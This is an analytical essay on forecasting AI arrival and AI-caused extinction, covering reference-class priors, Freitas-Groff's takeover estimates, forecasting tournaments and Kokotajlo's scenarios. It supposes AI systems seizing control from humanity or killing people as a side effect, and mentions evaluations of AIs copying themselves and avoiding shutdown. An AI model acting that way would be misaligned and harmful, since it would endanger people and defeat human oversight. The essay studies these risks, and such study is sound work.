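Davidson's best guess for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8%, about twice what the formula gives, because counting calendar years treats a year in the 2020s as no more productive than one in the 1960s. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as one trial. The field had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, which meant many more trials before 2036 and raised the estimate to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computing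 power behind the largest AI system raised it to about 15%. He gave these three ways of counting trials equal weight, reserved 10% for AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI so far. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% for 2036.

The decades of failure that people often cite as a reason to doubt AGI are strong evidence against it only if you expected quick success. Davidson gave an example in the comments on his *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*. Suppose you start with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and give the other 80% to Laplace's rule. The rule assigns such a high probability to early success that by 2020 you should be over 90% sure AGI is impossible, and your probability of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. If you start with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead,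 the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 29%, and your probability of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, the research group Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model, thought it made no sense to speak of a "first trial" and called the approach useless. Davidson agreed that research isn't really a series of independent attempts. But he had compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, choosing the inputs in a similar way, and after a few decades the two models' results were within a factor of two of each other. The inputs, which he chose largely by judgement, matter more than the assumption of repeated trials.

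Karnofsky concluded from Davidson's figures that the burden of proof was not enormous. Raising the probability from 20% to two-thirds by 2100 takes evidence eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and raising it from 8% to 10% by 2036 takes hardly any evidence. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he cited a survey of AI researchers that implied about 70% by 2100 and Cotra's model of computing costs, which gave about 80%.

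The claim about the most important century also needs Karnofsky's two further steps. Halving Davidson's 20% once for each step would still give 5%, which is fifty times the 1/1,000 from counting centuries. Most of the apparent burden of proof therefore came from choosing centuries as the reference class.

### Growth, hype and special centuries

Another objection was that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while transformative AI might mean 100% a year or more. Karnofsky answered, much as Hanson had with his growth modes, that growth has mostly sped up over history. One model that extends this trend reaches explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, between 2043 and 2065. Its author warned against reading the dates too closely, because the model can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky admitted that the recent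 steady growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

He also considered the complaint that AI enthusiasts have always promised too much. An Open Philanthropy review of past forecasts found that expectations of human-level AI were probably too high from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. By this account, the reference class contains roughly one failed wave of predictions about human-level AI.

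Karnofsky's more general complaint was that these objections would apply to anyone who claimed to live in the most important century. Some people, at some time, will presumably live in it, and a rule of rejecting all such claims would reliably mislead them. He made a similar point about waiting for expert consensus, and was willing to risk some self-delusion to do the right thing when it matters most.

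This is a good reason to investigate the claim, and perhaps to act on it, but it doesn't make the claim more probable. A rule that is wrong about one century in a thousand is still right about the other 999. His complaint is stronger when the prior is so low that no evidence people are likely to have could overcome it, which may be true of MacAskill's one in a hundred million.

By late 2026, AI had proved several famous conjectures, and Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 looked too low. Even the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel in spring 2026 put a demanding version of the milestone at 2050, assuming it comes this century.

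### From arrival to extinction

These priors concern when AI will arrive and how much this century will matter, not how likely a catastrophe is. Even MacAskill's very low prior is compatible with any risk of extinction. His hinge claim is partly that there will be an astronomical number of future people, so it would be false if AI killed everyone this century.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff looked for reference classes for the harm itself. He estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and separately the share of humanity's resources it would come to control. He called the work rough and asked readers to adjust the results.

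He gave the most weight to what happened when a much more intelligent species appeared. Soon after humans arrived, about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out, along with 67% of the genera (groups of closely related species). But gorillas and chimpanzees are intelligent too, and as far as he knew they had driven no species to extinction. If they belong in the reference class, the extinctions humans caused have to be averaged over all its members.

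| Who counts as the new intelligent species | Megafauna species lost | Megafauna genera lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 50% | 67% |
| An average great ape (8 species, 4 genera) | 6.3% | 17% |
| An average primate (450 species, 72 genera) | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Estimates based on the same animal extinctions differ by a factor of 600, depending on who counts as intelligent and whether you count species or genera. To use any of them, you also have to treat the share of species that humans wiped out as the chance that AI wipes out one particular species, humans. Humans are far more numerous and widespread than giant sloths were, but a superhuman AI might also be far more capable than Stone Age hunters.

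Freitas-Groff's class of past inventions has a different weakness, because the answer depends on how many inventions you think would have looked threatening at the time. Many have looked threatening and none has caused human extinction, but estimating the risk at exactly zero would be overconfident. He used a standard prior under which the estimated risk per invention, after n inventions and no extinctions, is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven threatening inventions give about 6%, and 81 give 0.6%, which is close to the range he reports.

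A record without extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of seven inventions carried a 48% risk of extinction, humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving them all. By the same test, surviving 81 inventions rules out only risks above about 5.5% per invention. Human extinction has never happened, so every class drawn from human history has a count of zero, and an estimate from a small class depends mostly on the prior.

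The lowest figures came from known threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. Their average risk over fifty years was about 0.005%, and none was above 0.06%. Freitas-Groff thought AI was likely to be more damaging than an accident because it can act on its own goals.

His priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1/10,000 to 1/6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For the fifty-year figures, the averages differ because of how they are calculated. An ordinary weighted mean gives 3.75% because the few large estimates dominate it, while a geometric mean of the odds gives 0.03% because the very small ones lower it.

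The priors for control of resources range from 5% to 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. One reference class was organisations, on the idea that a government or company is in some ways more intelligent than any individual in it. Organisations control between 5% and 50% of resources, depending on the measure, with an average of 20%.

A forecaster can get an estimate between 10% and 90% from these classes by asking about AI control, but can get one for extinction only by relying on the highest figures. Controlling 20% of resources also differs from having a 20% chance of taking over, and Freitas-Groff pointed out that AI control could even increase what humanity achieves. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, to fall between the two ranges. That leaves room for almost any estimate from a small fraction of 1% to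 more than 50%.

He knew this looked like reference class tennis, but he found that objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his data, the more weight forecasters give to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

### Whether any class will do

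In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that extinction from AI has no usable reference class. They accepted that usability is a matter of degree, since an analyst always has to choose a class. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on the data. A country leaving the eurozone is harder to classify, but it still resembles other failed negotiations and broken agreements. They considered animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that kill many people, and thought none of them was evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

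Freitas-Groff's figures support them on this point, because estimates that differ 600-fold for the same set of extinctions are much less reliable than an insurer's 20%. The animal cases also start with a more capable species that nobody controls, so they are evidence about what such a species does to others but not about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AI with asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has established a comparable relationship between small AI accidents and human extinction.

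They also doubted that a forecaster's track record could replace a reference class. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So you can't tell from a good record whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. This argument is much weaker against middling estimates. A forecaster who kept giving 30% to events that happen one time in a thousand would look bad within a few dozen questions.

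The best reply came from a commenter who accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but asked whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate the risk. They had also said that the 15% estimate from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times too high to call optimistic. That implies an optimistic estimate of about 0.015%, for which they gave no reference class.

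Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, because a government must be able to justify its policies to the people they restrict. Karnofsky had put the burden on the other side, arguing that the stakes were too high to wait for experts to agree. Both positions concern how to act under uncertainty, not how likely extinction is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked them to check that those policies would also help if it were high.

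## Sceptics' base rates put to the test, and the case for a middling estimate, 2022 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a forecaster's track record could make up for the lack of a reference class. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose authors include Tetlock, had already begun gathering evidence on this in 2022 by asking forecasters with good records and experts in the subject for the same probabilities. By 2025 it could score some of their answers.

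### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so on questions running past 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes to participants who wrote persuasive reasons.

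Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reported the median forecasts for extinction and catastrophe caused by AI. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
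| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Only the experts' 12% estimate for catastrophe falls within the middling range of 10% to 90%. Neither question covers a future in which most people survive but AI takes permanent control.

Participants with low forecasts used base rates in two ways. Some pointed to past AI predictions, in which, one team wrote, experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Others considered the base rate of the deaths themselves, and members of one team thought that killing nearly everyone was very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

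But much of their case depended on the details of how an AI could kill everyone. They argued that it would have to hunt down people who posed no threat to it, including about two million in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. One team compared these people to raccoons, which an AI at war with its human rivals would have no reason to exterminate. Worried participants replied that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal corroding. Both are inside-view arguments, so the superforecasters' 0.38% is not simply a base rate.

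Different expectations about when AGI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

The experts who took part were also an unusual sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and one commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

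Another commenter pointed to the institute's separate survey of the public. The public's estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and gave examples of very rare events. A member of the institute's staff expected the wording to matter less to experts and superforecasters, but the institute had not tested this.

Four months of discussion moved neither side much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were. The same explanation could apply to sceptics, since a superforecaster's estimate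 for 2100 can't be checked soon either.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. For eight weeks they read, debated, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

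The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments were not why they had changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

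The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, which makes any rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group, like Freitas-Groff, began with the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species. His range for the probability of human extinction includes the sceptics' figure, and its upper end is just below the concerned group's. After eight weeks, partly spent on reference class tennis, both sides were close to where they had begun.

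Neither class fits well. The slow-change class is a good guide to an ordinary decade, but the sceptics thought it 90% likely that this century would bring machines unlike anything in that class, so they needed a further reason to expect the years after such machines arrive to resemble the years before. The concerned group's class has the same weakness as Freitas-Groff's animal cases, since nobody controlled the more capable species to begin with.

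The institute also found that the concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter thought this followed from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with history has more to explain. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable, and that an argument that fails to persuade careful people with good forecasting records is probably weak. But the concerned group had summarised its own view as "survival requires many things to go right", which would make the sceptics the ones relying on a long chain of steps. How many steps an argument seems to need depends on which outcome you treat as normal, which depends on your starting reference class.

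One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 1.2 points. Sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of this kind than to theory.

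The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Including more outcomes explains some of the agreement, but much of the original disagreement was evidently about timing. Expecting slow change is a better reason to think a disaster will come later than to think it will never come. Both medians are middling even without averaging the two groups, although they are not estimates of extinction alone.

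### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
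| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in language models drove all four. If you treat them as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, which is useful evidence but far from decisive.

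The results weaken one of the sceptics' base rates, the record of over-optimistic AI predictions. On these questions, people who corrected for that record made their forecasts less accurate.

Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture.

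Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Trend extrapolation succeeded on these questions, but it can't be applied to human extinction in the same way because there is no past trend to extend.

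The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The superforecasters' poor results on AI benchmarks and their good records elsewhere are therefore both weak evidence about whether their 0.38% is right.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that a panel of both groups made in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists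 before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen in 2039 or earlier.

Multiplying the 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by about 2050. Since the previous summer, the panel's superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. None of these estimates is a probability of catastrophe, and in 2023 the two sides had agreed about powerful AI while their estimates of the danger still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

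### How a detailed scenario fared

In August 2021, two months after posting *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He described a next year that seemed plausible to him, then assumed it had happened and worked out the year after. Adding detail normally makes a forecast less likely to come true, and he did not expect everything in the story to happen.

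*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the evaluation, relied mostly on intuition, and had to decide which sentences counted as predictions.

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, reviewed the scenario with Kokotajlo up to the present. Kokotajlo had foreseen that chatbots would earn enough to cover their training costs, that models would improve their answers by writing notes to themselves, and that developers would then combine several models that check each other's work. He had also predicted that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. His forecast of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by then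 was too low.

Kokotajlo wrongly predicted that chip factories would ease the shortage by 2024. He also expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has been able to detect, and an internet split into separate systems for rival political camps. He predicted capable agents for 2025 but thought developers would build them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, when in fact they used mathematics, programming and web research.

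Some of the grading is open to dispute. In the scenario, no substantially bigger models appear in 2024. The 2025 assessment lists this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier pointed out that developers did train some bigger models that year. The assessment lists the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 among the worst misses, though a commenter thought that prediction was exactly right.

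Even graded harshly, the scenario did well for something written more than a year before ChatGPT. It shows that forecasters can sometimes get useful results by asking what people will do next with a technology, even without a reference class for the outcome. But Kokotajlo also used outside-view methods, such as extending the trend in model size, and he said he had been lucky with the exact years. It is also a single scenario, and people still discuss it partly because it turned out well, so a fair test of the method would include the detailed scenarios from 2021 that people have forgotten.

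The grader had the impression that the technical predictions did better than those about society. This matters because catastrophe depends on how companies and governments respond to AI as well as on what AI can do. *AI 2027*, the later scenario in which Kokotajlo and others describe AI taking control from humanity, also requires more technological changes than the 2021 story did. When Collier asked how much the earlier success should increase people's trust in the later scenario, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

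They also disagreed about what history implies. Kokotajlo made Karnofsky's point that growth has sped up, and asked which trend people are extrapolating when they call rapid growth unprecedented. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an industrial revolution.

### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

Someone who can't tell which of the 2023 groups to believe might average their final figures. The arithmetic mean of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is about 10%, at the bottom of the middling range. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The two groups' odds are 0.0012 and 0.25. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%.

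Changing the weights moves the answer further.

| Weight on the sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The arithmetic mean suits a forecaster who thinks one of the two groups has the right account, gives each an even chance, and would adopt the right group's figure on learning which it was. The mean hardly depends on how low the sceptics' estimate is. If they had said one in a million, it would still be about 10%, half of the concerned group's 20%.

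The geometric mean suits a forecaster who thinks both groups have weighed real evidence and wants an estimate halfway between theirs, counting every tenfold change in the odds as the same distance. If the sceptical figure were one in a million, the mean would fall to 0.05%. It also fails if anyone answers zero, as some superforecasters did in 2022, because a single zero makes the whole mean zero.

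There is good evidence for pooling forecasts in general. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy on the resolved questions by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. Neither short-run scores nor eight weeks of argument showed which side to trust about catastrophe, so ignoring either is hard to justify. An arithmetic mean below 1% would require giving the concerned group less than 4.5% of the weight, which is a lot of confidence in the sceptics given how they did at forecasting AI benchmarks.

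The case against pooling these two numbers is that they don't meet the conditions under which pooling worked. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that partly cancel. Each group shared a starting point, so the 22 participants provided something closer to two independent opinions than to 22. The organisers also chose the even split. If they had recruited 18 sceptics and four concerned participants, and everyone had given their group's median, the arithmetic mean would have been 3.7%.

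The tournament's success with medians also does little to support a middling estimate. When a group is split into two distant camps, the median falls inside the larger camp, so replacing one concerned participant with a sceptic could move the median from around 10% to well below 1%.

The 10% therefore comes from the averaging rule and the equal weights, not from a reference class. It is a form of deference, so a forecaster defending it needs evidence about how far to trust each group. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will have answers in 2030, but the institute has left open how much being right about 2030 should count towards anyone's estimate for 2100.
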